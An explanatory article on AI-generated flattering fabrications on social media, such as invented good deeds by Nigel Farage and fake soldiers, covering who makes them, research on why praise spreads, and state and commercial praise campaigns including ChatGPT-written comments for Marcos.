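# Fabricated good news: how flattering AI-generated stories build online audiences and influence

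## What a fabricated good-news story is and who makes it

A flattering fabrication is an invented story that makes its subject, or the reader's own group, look good. On Facebook, it is usually an AI-generated or AI-altered picture with a caption of a few paragraphs, in which a politician, athlete or singer does something kind that never happened. Fact-checkers in Europe, North America and Australia have reported large numbers of invented celebrity and political stories since 2025, many of them flattering. One of the fullest accounts of flattering ones is *Revealed*, an investigation that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published in May 2026.

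### The 47 dogs

The lead example is a post about 47 dogs and Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing party Reform UK. The picture shows Farage in a suit, crouching on a step beside a dog in a blue cape. According to the caption, he and his partner, Laure Ferrari, had bought an animal shelter that was about to close over unpaid bills. In the story, lorries arrived the next morning with beds, food and toys, and a sign went up over every kennel naming the couple as benefactors. The picture is AI-generated, and the story appears to be entirely invented. UK Defence Journal found the same story on a page called BritNews Uncut. It pointed out that the text didn't include the name of a kennel or town, and that no British or French news outlet had reported anything of the kind.

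The post drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions and more than 4,000 comments. Many commenters on posts like this one recognized that the stories were fabricated, but others believed them. One person who believed the story about the dogs wrote, "Many people will vote for a person who shows compassion to animals."

Full Fact recorded over 100 such posts on 11 Facebook pages, with more than 380,000 reactions between them. That is an average of about 3,800 a post, so the dog story was unusually popular. Most of the posts were about Farage, who in other stories saved abandoned baby twins, gave up a first-class plane seat to a veteran and donated millions for homeless centres across Kent. Others flattered Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister; Zia Yusuf, Reform's home affairs spokesman; and Rupert Lowe, the MP who leads the rival party Restore Britain and who, in the story, rescued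 a Manchester café that had once fed him for free. In a few posts, the politician was recovering in hospital or won a shouting match with a television presenter.

One of the nastier examples, covered in Full Fact's *Picture of child with cancer edited to include Nigel Farage* (2026), is an image of Farage at the bedside of a seven-year-old girl whose "final wish" was supposedly to meet him. The child was actually an American boy who had died of leukaemia a few months earlier, aged 11. Somebody had added Farage to a family photograph of the boy with his father. One version of the image received 12,000 reactions.

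The pages had names such as "Britain Awakens" and "Political Brief UK". Facebook shows which countries the accounts that manage a page are in. Ten of the 11 pages appeared to have at least one such account in Vietnam, and sometimes another in the United States or Hong Kong. Facebook gave no location for the eleventh. All 11 pages had bought adverts aimed at people in the UK. The adverts, more than 60 in total, reached an estimated 220,000 accounts, though some accounts may have been counted more than once. The adverts that Full Fact saw did not include the invented stories. Many showed a photograph of Farage and asked people who still supported him to press a button.

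Several of the pages stayed up until March 2026, when BBC Wales, which was also reporting on the posts, contacted Meta, Facebook's owner. Another page disappeared later, and Meta removed the remaining six after Full Fact got in touch. The company said they had broken its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. (Meta pays Full Fact to check posts on its platforms, though it has no say in what Full Fact publishes.)

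Full Fact acknowledged some large gaps in its investigation. It could not verify where the people behind the managing accounts were or say for certain why they published the stories, and none of them replied to its messages. It also could not find out whether Meta had paid them through its monetisation programme, which rewards page owners according to how their posts perform, because Meta did not answer that question. Full Fact found no evidence of a link between the pages and the politicians or parties they praised. Reform UK said it had no affiliation with any of the pages, and Sunak's office called a post about a medical procedure "not factual".

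### Pages, farms and operations

A Facebook page is a public profile for a topic, a brand or a person. Users follow it, and several people can run it, but readers see the page's name rather than the names of those who run it. Engagement is the industry's term for reactions, comments, shares and clicks, which Facebook uses as a signal when deciding what to show each user. A content farm is a business that mass-produces cheap posts or articles to earn advertising or platform payments. An influence operation is an organised and deceptive effort to shift opinion or behaviour on behalf of a political or strategic client. Both can run hundreds of pages under false names and write about Nigel Farage, but they differ in who wants the result and why.

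The platform's own rules no longer settle which is which. The rule category that comes up most often in public discussion is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* now defines it as sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An older version, still visible in the page's change log, also required the operators to "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but Meta has since removed that condition.

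The deletion matters for good-news stories. A content farm does not much care about public debate, so under the old wording it fell outside the category however well it hid. Under the new wording it could fall inside. Taken literally, the text would even let Meta charge a Vietnamese advertising business with "foreign interference" for posing as British, since Meta defines that offence by whether the operators and their audience are in different countries and does not mention governments or political aims. (On another of its pages, Meta still describes coordinated inauthentic behaviour as an effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, so the company is not entirely consistent.)

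There has also always been a large lower tier of deception that falls short of the coordinated kind. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that the company routinely acted against such deception, and conceded that there were grey areas. In its statement about the British pages, Meta referred only to "inauthentic behaviour", not "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". This is weak evidence that Meta did not regard the pages as an influence operation, and it does not establish who ran them.

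Fuller findings, when there are any, come in takedown reports, in which a platform or AI company describes the deceptive networks it has removed. Meta has published these reports since 2017 and, according to its list of them, recently moved from quarterly to twice-yearly editions. The latest, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), repeats that the company acts on deceptive behaviour and coordination whatever the content. That is a sensible rule for enforcement, but it means Meta does not have to decide whether a story was flattering, or for whose benefit, before deleting it.

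### Three possible makers

Businesses seeking advertising money are the obvious candidates for inventing good deeds by politicians they have no connection with. Full Fact found that many of the pages put links in the comments to outside websites, where longer versions of the stories appeared beside adverts for things like PDF readers. *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a Belgian and Dutch investigation into the wider trade. It covered more than 750 Facebook pages, many of them apparently run by a Vietnamese firm called BeeUp, whose chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, agreed to talk to the journalists on camera. The pages published almost a million posts in two years, made up of soap-opera gossip, invented family dramas, false reports of celebrities' deaths and some politics. Lead Stories has also found at least 300 similar pages aimed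 at Americans. In some of their stories a celebrity gives money away or wins a prize, while in others a celebrity is dying or backs a cause they never supported.

A second possibility is a client who wants the praise itself. Meta's August 2026 report describes a clear case, though it did not involve animal-rescue stories. ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organisation founded by Moscow's city government, worked with a Russian public relations firm to improve the American image of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. The operators placed favourable articles on "pay-to-play" news sites and promoted them with adverts. They also promoted genuine Reuters and Politico pieces about Dmitriev, and ran surveys to find out whether Americans viewed him positively. The surveys distinguish this operation from a content farm, which has no reason to spend money on finding out whether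 anyone's opinion of Dmitriev has improved.

Other operators build an audience first and use it later. Meta removed a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russian individuals, that ran patriotic adverts with no political content to attract real followers, then showed them political posts. The later use can also be theft. The same report describes more than 500,000 accounts and pages that filled Facebook groups with AI images, celebrity bait and emotive religious or political posts. People who responded were told they had won a prize, then asked to pay a fee to release it. Meta's older rules listed part of this as "inauthentic audience building", which meant using fake accounts to win viewers or followers while misleading them about an account's origin, ownership or purpose. The current version no longer lists it separately.

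Any of the three makers could have produced the story about the 47 dogs, since nothing in its picture or caption is specific to one of them. The advertising business wants Farage's admirers to react, because reactions spread the post to more people, some of whom will click through to the adverts. A client who wanted Farage to look kind would want the same reactions. So would somebody collecting an audience, because the 40,000 people who reacted have shown that they like Farage and respond to sad stories. The paid advert asking supporters to press a button could also serve any of the three, as cheap promotion, a count of them, or a way to sort future targets. All three have a reason to pose as British, and all three can use the same image generators.

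### What could tell them apart

Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022) proposes sorting evidence about who is behind an influence operation into three types, technical, behavioural and contextual. These roughly correspond to digital traces, the operators' habits and the political setting. Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopts a modified version, and NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) adds levels of confidence and a scale for how far a state is responsible. These methods are useful, but they were designed for cases in which investigators already suspect a client. With the dog pages, investigators first need to establish whether there is a client at all, and the best evidence for that is probably the money, the shared infrastructure and what the pages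 do next.

Money should be the best of these, because the direction of payment differs. A content farm has to take in more than it spends, while a client's contractor gets a fee from somebody and can run pages that lose money indefinitely. Outsiders see only part of this, such as whether a page links to a site full of adverts, which points towards a farm, and what the page spends on promotion. BritNews Uncut, the page that UK Defence Journal examined, was created on 27 November 2025 and was buying adverts by 1 December, each for under $100. Several lacked the disclaimer that Facebook requires on political advertising. A business buying its first followers might spend sums this small, but so might a cautious propagandist. Income records would be much more informative, but Meta, the advertising companies and the banks hold them.

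Shared infrastructure is easier to find from outside. In *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies*, Reinwald (2026) looked at three pages posing as Australian news outlets. They published identical posts at the same moment, linked to the same website, and listed email addresses from the same Hanoi-based page-management service, FbTarget. All three had changed names several times, and some of the old names belonged to fan pages for the British soap opera *Emmerdale*. The website's contact page also listed BeeUp. This is good evidence that the pages were managed together, but weaker evidence of who managed them. The cybercrime investigator Ken Gamble told Reinwald that anyone in the world can use a marketing tool, and that without deeper technical work it would be "premature to rule out other actors or sinister motivations". Meta has access to data that outsiders lack. In the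 prize scam, it found a small number of devices connected to a huge number of accounts, and coded strings in the posts that it took to be campaign-tracking markers. Even then, the network was identified as fraud by where its victims ended up, which the devices alone would not have shown.

The British pages' behaviour over time does offer a clue to who runs them. They praised Farage, but they also praised Lowe, who leads a competing party, and Sunak, who belongs to a third. The stories were also interchangeable. Full Fact's *Pictures showing Nigel Farage in hospital recovering from surgery are fake* (2026) debunks a story much like the one about Sunak's convalescence that his office had to deny. BritNews Uncut ran its good-news stories next to a post in which Farage supposedly vowed to "obliterate" traitors in Whitehall, and its links led to a site with invented scandals about Taylor Swift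 and Oprah Winfrey. A client of Farage's, or an admirer with money to spend, seems unlikely to have paid for that mixture, but a business that tries every famous name and keeps the ones that get clicks would naturally produce it. The most likely maker of the story about the 47 dogs is therefore a content farm, and both outside experts Full Fact consulted said they knew of people churning out fake posts for money.

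The same evidence does much less to rule out an audience-gatherer, who would also mix stories about Farage with stories about Taylor Swift. A page that collects followers for advertising may look identical for months to one that collects them for some later purpose, and the owner may not have decided between the two. Dali Kaafar, who directs Macquarie University's cyber security centre, told Reinwald that a network built for profit can distribute misleading or polarising narratives once it has an audience. The only conclusive evidence would be a page's switch to that later purpose. Meta deleted the six British pages in May 2026, so nobody will now see whether they would have switched.

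## Why invent praise instead of an attack

A business that makes up its stories could invent attacks on Nigel Farage as easily as praise, and attacks find an audience too. *Hate for profit* (2026), by extremism researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes a commercial network in Sri Lanka that earned money by spreading anti-migrant messages aimed at the UK. Its operators were probably after many of the same readers as the pages that praised Farage. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) found at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used real influencers' faces, with AI voices and redrawn lips, to deliver divisive scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between August and November 2026, these accounts posted 3,201 videos and drew 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 a video.

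So praise needs some explaining. There are six plausible reasons for choosing it:

1. Fans want something nice to share.
2. The person praised has little reason to complain.
3. Defamation law requires harm to somebody's reputation.
4. Platforms write their misinformation rules around harm.
5. Advertisers prefer pleasant surroundings.
6. Fact-checkers deal with dangerous claims first.

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the first of these reasons at length, though with real news and political posts. The other five are inferences from what a sensible operator would want. The people behind the British pages never answered Full Fact's messages, so nobody knows whether they considered any of these reasons.

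### Something for fans to share

A Farage supporter can share the story about the 47 dogs without starting an argument. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, argued that this matters because most people would rather be known for sharing upbeat stories than for upsetting their friends. To test the idea, they used software to record all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. One in five of these articles made the newspaper's list of those readers emailed most often. A program counted the positive and negative words in each article, and human raters scored 2,566 of the articles for awe, anger, anxiety and sadness. Berger and Milkman also controlled for how long each article had spent in each part of the home page, since readers might email an article more simply because it was displayed prominently.

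An article one standard deviation more positive than average was 13% more likely to make the list, but the particular emotion mattered more than whether it was pleasant. The same increase in awe raised an article's chances by 30%, in anger by 34% and in anxiety by 21%, while in sadness it lowered them by 16%. Berger and Milkman attribute this to arousal, meaning how physically stirred up a person feels. Awe, anger and anxiety move people to act, which includes sharing, while sadness makes them passive. In a small experiment, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read the more infuriating version were much more willing to share it (5.71 against 3.37 on a seven-point scale), and their level of arousal accounted for the difference.

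One of the articles that scored highly for positivity had the headline "Tony Award for Philanthropy", which is fairly similar to a story about a politician buying a dog shelter. Berger and Milkman's definition of awe also includes admiration for someone who overcomes adversity. These results suggest that a story about an invented good deed would probably spread well, but one about a dying child would not.

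*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite. The study used the records of Upworthy, an American website that marketed itself as a positive news outlet and became famous for clickbait. Upworthy wrote several headlines for one story, showed them to different readers at random and counted the clicks. Filtering reduced the study's main sample from 22,743 of these experiments to 12,448, with 53,699 headlines that readers had seen more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

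These are relative changes. The average headline got clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%. The gain is tiny for a single story but worthwhile for a farm that publishes hundreds of thousands. The results for individual emotions also contradict Berger and Milkman's. Sad words raised clicks, joyful and fearful words lowered them, and angry words made no detectable difference.

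Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, this is the best evidence of cause and effect on the question. But every comparison was between headlines for the same story, so it shows how wording affects clicks, not which kinds of events people prefer to read about. The dog story ends happily, but a headline about its beginning, with abandoned dogs and unpaid bills, would be full of negative words, and the story would still flatter Farage. Robertson and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence against the appeal of flattering stories. It may help explain why so many of them start with a death, an illness or a debt, though that is a guess.

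Political posts are a harder test. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the poster's own political side or to its opponents (the out-group), including politicians' names. Each word about opponents raised the odds of a share by about 67%, while each word about the poster's own side raised them by about 5%, which was not statistically significant. Each negative emotional word raised the odds by 14%, and each positive one lowered them by 5%.

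Two results behind these averages are more favorable to praise. Each word about the author's own side was associated with about 57% more "love" reactions, and the dog post's 40,000 reactions were likes and loves. On the Facebook pages of conservative news outlets, the closest match to the audience for the Farage posts, each word about the outlet's own side was associated with 37% more shares, and each word about opponents with 35% more. On liberal outlets' Facebook pages, the figures were zero and 57%. The conservative-outlet result comes from one of eight datasets, the data are American, and a post can mention Donald Trump without praising him. Still, the result suggests that posts about one's own side can spread as well as posts about opponents.

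Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, came closer to measuring praise itself. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to label whether each of 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 partisan American accounts expressed solidarity with its own side or hostility to the other. The posts came from July 2024, when a gunman shot Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden gave up his campaign. The table shows how much more engagement (all reactions and shares combined) posts with each quality received than posts without it.

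| Period in July 2024 | Conservative: solidarity | Conservative: hostility | Liberal: solidarity | Liberal: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | 36% | 43% | 20% | 47% |
| After the shooting | 53% | 20% | 3% (not significant) | 55% |
| After Biden's withdrawal | 26% | 51% | 91% | 79% |

Solidarity overtook hostility on whichever side had just had the crisis. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko et al., 2024) had already reported a similar pattern in Ukraine, where solidarity became a dominant predictor of engagement after Russia's 2022 invasion.

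The quiet week in the top row may be more useful for understanding content farms. Conservative posts expressing solidarity did almost as well as hostile ones, and the margins of error overlap. Yet over the whole month, 8% of conservative posts expressed solidarity, while 24% expressed hostility. A farm looking for a gap in the market might notice how few solidarity posts there were. If a threat to a leader makes supporters rally, the invented hospital stories about Farage and Sunak might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

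### Why the results conflict

Arousal explains part of the disagreement. It can explain why awe and anger both spread by email and why posts that make partisans angry succeed, but it cannot explain the Upworthy results, in which sadness helped and anger had no effect.

Robertson and colleagues think the reason is that clicking is private. People click on what they want to read but share what they want others to see them reading, so a sad headline can get many clicks and few shares. *Signals in the Noise* (2025), summarising earlier research, also reports that positive posts generally get more likes, while negative or controversial ones often get more comments and fewer endorsements. The same post can therefore score high or low on engagement, depending on what researchers count. *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (2026) reports that positive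 emotion was the most contagious of seven kinds on the social network Vent, but it measured which emotion users attached to their own next post, which is very different from sharing a story.

The audience matters at least as much. New York Times readers told Berger and Milkman that they mostly shared articles with friends (42%) and relatives (40%). Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, studied the same newspaper more than a decade later, along with the Guardian, the Daily Mail and the New York Post. They matched 95,282 articles to the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them, and negative articles got 91% more shares overall. Negative New York Times articles were also shared more on both platforms. The two studies cover different years and score articles differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests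 that people share uplifting articles with friends and relatives and alarming ones with their social media followers.

Rathje and colleagues offer a similar explanation. People share things to look good, and on a page full of fellow partisans, that may mean attacking the other party. Pournaki and Olbrich's *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) covers over 17 million German tweets, about a third of which antagonised somebody. The accounts that spread messages within each political camp retweeted attacks and criticism up to twice as often as other tweets.

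Watson and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that praise should do well on Facebook. Negative articles had a larger advantage there (98%) than on Twitter (34%), and a larger advantage for right-leaning newspapers than for left-leaning ones. Sport was an exception, with negative articles sometimes doing better and sometimes worse, which at least fits the large number of invented stories about kind athletes. Watson and colleagues also list earlier studies that found the opposite, including one of Dutch news in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did.

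Differences in audience and measure probably explain most of the conflict, and arousal less of it than Berger and Milkman hoped. Praise seems to do well among people who already like its subject, and when success is measured in likes. Attacks do better when partisans share news publicly. The pages that praised Farage had an audience that already liked him, and their posts drew the kind of reaction that praise tends to get.

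### What tone do AI-made falsehoods have?

All of that research concerns posts and articles in general, most of them presumably true. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied falsehoods. They used Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. They gathered all 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025, and used a language model to find the 6,024 (7.33%) that volunteers had identified in their notes as containing AI-generated material. They used the same model to classify each post by tone, topic, believability and potential for harm. Three human coders checked samples of these classifications and agreed with the ones for tone about 93% of the time.

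The AI-generated posts were more often positive than the other misleading posts (12.37% against 10.07%) and less often negative (60.56% against 72.25%). The rest were neutral, about 27% of the AI-generated posts and 18% of the others. The AI-generated posts' negative share was therefore about 12 percentage points lower, while their neutral share was more than nine points higher and their positive share only about two points higher. Drolsbach and colleagues describe AI-generated misinformation as more positive, which is true, but "less negative" would be more informative. There were about 745 positive AI-generated posts and roughly ten times as many positive misleading posts that no note had linked to AI.

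The AI-generated posts also covered lighter topics. Entertainment made up 18.73% of them and 9.89% of the others, while politics made up 38.78% and 46.94%. The model rated 38% of the AI-generated posts as low in harm, against 28% of the others. It rated 77% as low in believability, against 62%.

AI-generated misleading posts got 15.91% more reposts, 19.25% more likes and 12.28% more views than other misleading posts, after controls for tone, topic, pictures, the size and age of the account and several other factors. Because the comparison controls for tone, a pleasant tone can't explain the difference, so these figures aren't evidence that AI-made praise goes viral.

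Tone had its own effect on engagement. Negative posts got 26.50% more reposts and 11.96% more likes than neutral ones, although X showed them to fewer people. Positive posts got about 14% more reposts than neutral ones (from the model's coefficient of 0.135), but in additional checks by Drolsbach and colleagues, they had no reliable advantage in likes. Negative posts would be expected to get about 10% more reposts than positive ones.

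Praise therefore accounts for at most one in eight of the AI-generated falsehoods in the sample, and it does not simply outperform attack. It could still be a good choice for a particular page. The calculation assumes that a positive tone has the same effect on AI-generated posts as on all the others, so it cannot be used to compare how AI-generated pictures of a kind politician and a cruel one would do. The "positive" label is also broad, covering jokes and pretty pictures as well as praise for a person.

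A bigger problem is that the sample contains only posts that somebody had flagged. Someone has to care enough to write a note, and people who disagree about politics have to find it helpful. Few people have a reason to write one about a fake story of a rescued dog. Drolsbach and colleagues concede that their method may favour visible or controversial cases. If so, the true share of pleasant AI-generated falsehoods is probably higher than 12%, though by an unknown amount. The data also come from X and end in January 2025, before most of the known Facebook stories about kind politicians appeared.

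### Staying out of trouble

The five remaining reasons are all versions of the claim that praise is safer than attack. They sound convincing, but none has much direct evidence.

One possible reason to invent praise is that its subject is unlikely to complain. A politician who demands the removal of a story about him saving dogs has to admit publicly that he didn't save them, which is awkward. Reform UK disowned the British pages and Sunak's office disputed a story about a medical procedure, but neither response was much of a campaign. This explanation is weaker when flattering stories involve other people, as they often do. The family of the boy whose photograph somebody altered to include Farage had good reason to object, as did any television presenter who lost an invented shouting match. An operator trying to avoid all complaints would have left these people out.

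The legal argument is correct. In England, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, and a false story about someone buying beds for dogs does not do that. But this probably doesn't influence the people running these pages. BritNews Uncut also led its readers to invented scandals about Taylor Swift and Oprah Winfrey, who can both afford lawyers. Anyone who wants to sue must also identify the operator, who may well be in another country. The risk of a lawsuit is therefore so low that operators gain little by avoiding it.

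Misinformation rules are a more plausible explanation. Tony Brunt, a New Zealand historian, writes in Samoa News Hub's *Fake Historical Posts Are Booming* that Meta will not take down a page merely for posting lies. This is his reading of the policy in an opinion piece, but it fits with Meta's statement about the British pages, in which the company accused them of "harmful" misinformation and inauthentic behaviour, not just of posting falsehoods. The harm ratings from X fit too, since the AI-generated posts were more often harmless. But Meta did remove the Farage pages, so praise did not prevent removal. At most it may have delayed it, as several pages stayed up until journalists wrote to the company.

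The advertising argument is weaker. Large companies try to keep their adverts away from violence and hatred, which could favour pleasant stories. But the sites behind the Farage stories carried adverts for products such as PDF readers, whose makers are unlikely to be fussy about where their adverts appear. The Sri Lankan network that ISD investigated also earned money from hostility to migrants. Praise may earn slightly more per reader, but showing this would require the farms' financial records.

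Fact-checkers have limited staff, and it would be reasonable for them to check a fake cancer cure before a fake dog rescue. They still cover both kinds of story. Full Fact devoted an investigation to fake dog rescues, and Lead Stories was still writing about AI-generated celebrity stories in November 2026. There seems to be no published comparison of how long flattering and dangerous falsehoods last before somebody checks them.

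These reasons could matter even if no operator has thought about them. Suppose a farm publishes all kinds of stories and copies whatever does well. If nasty stories about politicians lead to more complaints, notes and deletions, the farm will gradually publish more flattering ones, without anyone having decided that praise is safer. This is also an inference, but it assumes less foresight from people who are mostly trying to get clicks.

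### Praising the reader's own group

A story can also flatter readers by praising someone like them. This removes some of the remaining difficulties, because the person praised doesn't have to exist.

*Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Facebook videos of entirely AI-generated American soldiers. One page, "America's Honor", started posting in July 2026, during the US war against Iran, and had over 113,000 followers by early October. In one of its videos, a soldier at a hilltop outpost asks viewers not to scroll past and to remember, if he stops coming home, that he was someone's son. This is followed by the request, "If you still support our veterans, hit that follow button." The adverts for the Farage pages used almost the same formula.

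An invented soldier has no press office to deny the story and no reputation to damage. He has far more potential fans than any one politician, since many people who dislike Farage or Trump are fond of soldiers. He is also harder to scroll past than a politician, because ignoring a young man who may be about to die feels like a small betrayal.

The technique is older than the war with Iran. *AI-generated Images of Ukrainian Soldiers as a Tool for Media Manipulation* (Poliakova, Savchuk and colleagues, 2025) traces images of invented Ukrainian soldiers on Facebook back to 2022. In 2023 the soldiers were mostly brave defenders, men in freezing trenches, and lonely recruits asking for birthday wishes or prayers. Newly married couples in uniform appeared in 2024, along with soldiers who had lost limbs, as real amputees became a more common sight in Ukraine. Some pictures showed wives carrying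 legless husbands on their backs. The pages had names like "Praying for peace in Ukraine" and "Birthday greetings", or offered celebrity gossip. Many asked readers to comment "Amen".

Poliakova and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they can describe the kinds of images but not how common each kind is. They also noticed that some posts in nearly empty groups received hundreds or thousands of reactions at once, and they call this unequivocal proof of bots. That claim is too strong, because Facebook also shows posts to people who don't follow the page. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that every reaction came from a Ukrainian who was moved by the post.

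Some pages had a motive other than advertising. Two Ukrainian groups, Behind the News and the Institute of Mass Information, joined the prayer chats that some of the pages and related YouTube channels promoted. They concluded that the Church of Almighty God, a Chinese religious movement, was using the pictures to find recruits. One of the Facebook pages, "Orthodoxy † Power in prayer", had 65 managers in Spain and one in Ukraine. Praise suits recruiters because someone who has just typed "Amen" under a picture of a wounded soldier is probably more open to an invitation to pray than someone who has just read an attack.

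Images that praise soldiers can also be bleak, and can leave the army's supporters expecting defeat. While Ukrainian troops were fighting for the city of Avdiivka in late 2023 and early 2024, a series of images appeared on the theme "Avdiivka asks for prayers". They showed the soldiers as heroic, but Poliakova and colleagues thought the overall mood of the images was one of hopelessness and despair.

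Fabricated stories praise civilians too. Brunt's article for Samoa News Hub is about "Dr Pita Faleolo", a Samoan who supposedly worked his way up from nothing to become a professor of Pacific studies at Auckland University. No such person ever worked there. The story came from the Facebook page "Kiwi Proudly", which gained 41,000 followers within several weeks. It publishes several posts a day, most of them about invented people from New Zealand or the Pacific islands, with AI-generated photographs. Clues on a related page suggest the operators are in India. Brunt believes they want money from Meta, though Meta was not paying them when he wrote.

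A life story like Faleolo's is harder to disprove than the story about the dogs, which a journalist can check by asking Farage's party or looking for the shelter. Most readers can't check whether an unfamiliar academic existed, and the story is plausible because, as Brunt points out, people like him do exist. The story also flatters Samoan readers, and New Zealanders who like to think hard work pays off in their country.

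Kiwi Proudly mixes inspiring lives with stories about racism, poverty and unfair institutions, a formula Brunt calls "Feel Good / Feel Bad". The two fit together because a story about overcoming adversity has to include the adversity, and if the hero stands for the reader's own people, someone else is usually to blame for it. The writer can turn the same invented life into a tribute or a grievance by changing how much of the story is about the obstacle.

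## Governments and campaigns that spread praise of themselves

Nobody has shown that a client paid for the stories about Nigel Farage. In other cases, there is a known or strongly suspected client who wants praise. In the best-documented example, which predates generative AI, officials in one Chinese district wrote tens of thousands of mostly cheerful comments by hand in 2013 and 2014 and passed them off as the opinions of ordinary citizens.

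### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. The emails exposed part of what Chinese internet users call the "50c party", people who secretly post comments at the government's direction. The name comes from a rumour that they earn half a yuan per comment. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 of these posts from the emails, where staff had reported them to claim credit, for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. They found no sign of the fee. More than 200 government agencies, including the local sports and tax bureaus, contributed 99.3% of the posts, apparently as part of their employees' jobs.

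King and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen posts and found none that argued with anyone or taunted a foreign country, although journalists and many scholars had assumed that the 50c party argued with the government's critics. They estimated that about 80% of the full set was "cheerleading", such as slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs, or simply "I love China". Another 14% praised officials and policies or made polite suggestions. Their definition of cheerleading excluded praise of particular leaders, so the Zhanggong staff mostly flattered the reader's country, much as the Facebook videos of invented soldiers do, and praised officials much less often.

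The 80% figure is probably too high for the programme as a whole. More than 18,000 of the posts, about two-fifths of the total, came from a single burst about martyrs around the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honour their dead. Staff may also have reported only the posts they thought their superiors would like. To check this, King and colleagues downloaded 167,977 posts from the 498 accounts that the emails had revealed on the microblogging site Weibo. Cheerleading made up 51% of these posts, and argument was still rare at 6%.

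The researchers then looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found that 64% of the posts there were cheerleading. To check that they had picked the right accounts, they posed as admirers and sent the owners private messages asking whether they had any experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who answered, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators from Zhanggong and 19% of a comparison group that should have contained almost no commentators. Only 6.5% of the people messaged replied, though the gap between the groups is large.

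The paper is best known for its estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues extrapolated this from the 30,215 posts that Zhanggong's staff reported in one year. They multiplied that number by about five, because they had found about five times as many suspicious accounts in the district as appeared in the emails. They then scaled the result up to the province and the country by number of internet users. The last step seems to contain an error, because the calculation for Jiangxi uses a figure of about 20 million internet users, but the calculation for China divides Jiangxi's posts by 14.68 million. Using the same number in both places gives about 328 million posts. Both totals are based on one district, and King and colleagues gave no margin of error.

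The posts were spread unevenly. In *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, Miller (2016) estimated that government commentators wrote about 15% of the comments on 19 popular Chinese news sites. By contrast, King and colleagues' total would be well under 1% of all Chinese social media posts.

King and colleagues argue that the cheerleading is meant to distract, since changing the subject usually ends an argument better than a rebuttal does. The timing of some bursts supports this. On the day of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, Zhanggong's office reported that it had already created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. The Qingming burst is weaker evidence because, although the festival has been a focus for protest, a propaganda office would probably post about martyrs that week anyway. King and colleagues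 concede that in some cases the staff could have been doing routine propaganda without much thought. They did not measure whether the posts distracted anybody.

In an editorial, the Global Times, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, objected that the researchers knew China only superficially, confused official statements with ordinary comments, and made the 50c party look omnipotent. As King and colleagues point out in notes to their translation, the editorial did not deny that the emails were real or dispute the main findings. It defended opinion guidance as something Chinese society generally accepts. Among comments that took a side, 82% on the newspaper's website agreed, compared with 30% on Weibo.

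### Making a politician look popular

Marketing companies now produce similar comments with language models, usually for politicians who face rivals. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes one such campaign in the Philippines, which OpenAI traced to the marketing firm Comm&Sense Inc. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about President Bongbong Marcos, asked it to suggest themes for replies, and then had it write large batches of comments of up to ten words each. They also ran five TikTok channels that posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of accounts posted the comments under the videos.

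The comments praised Marcos or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte, and some called her "Princess Fiona". The operators also asked ChatGPT for sales pitches describing the campaign's results. This is good evidence of who ran the campaign but not of who paid for it, and OpenAI mentions only a "presumed" client. The firm had not responded to a request for comment when the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*.

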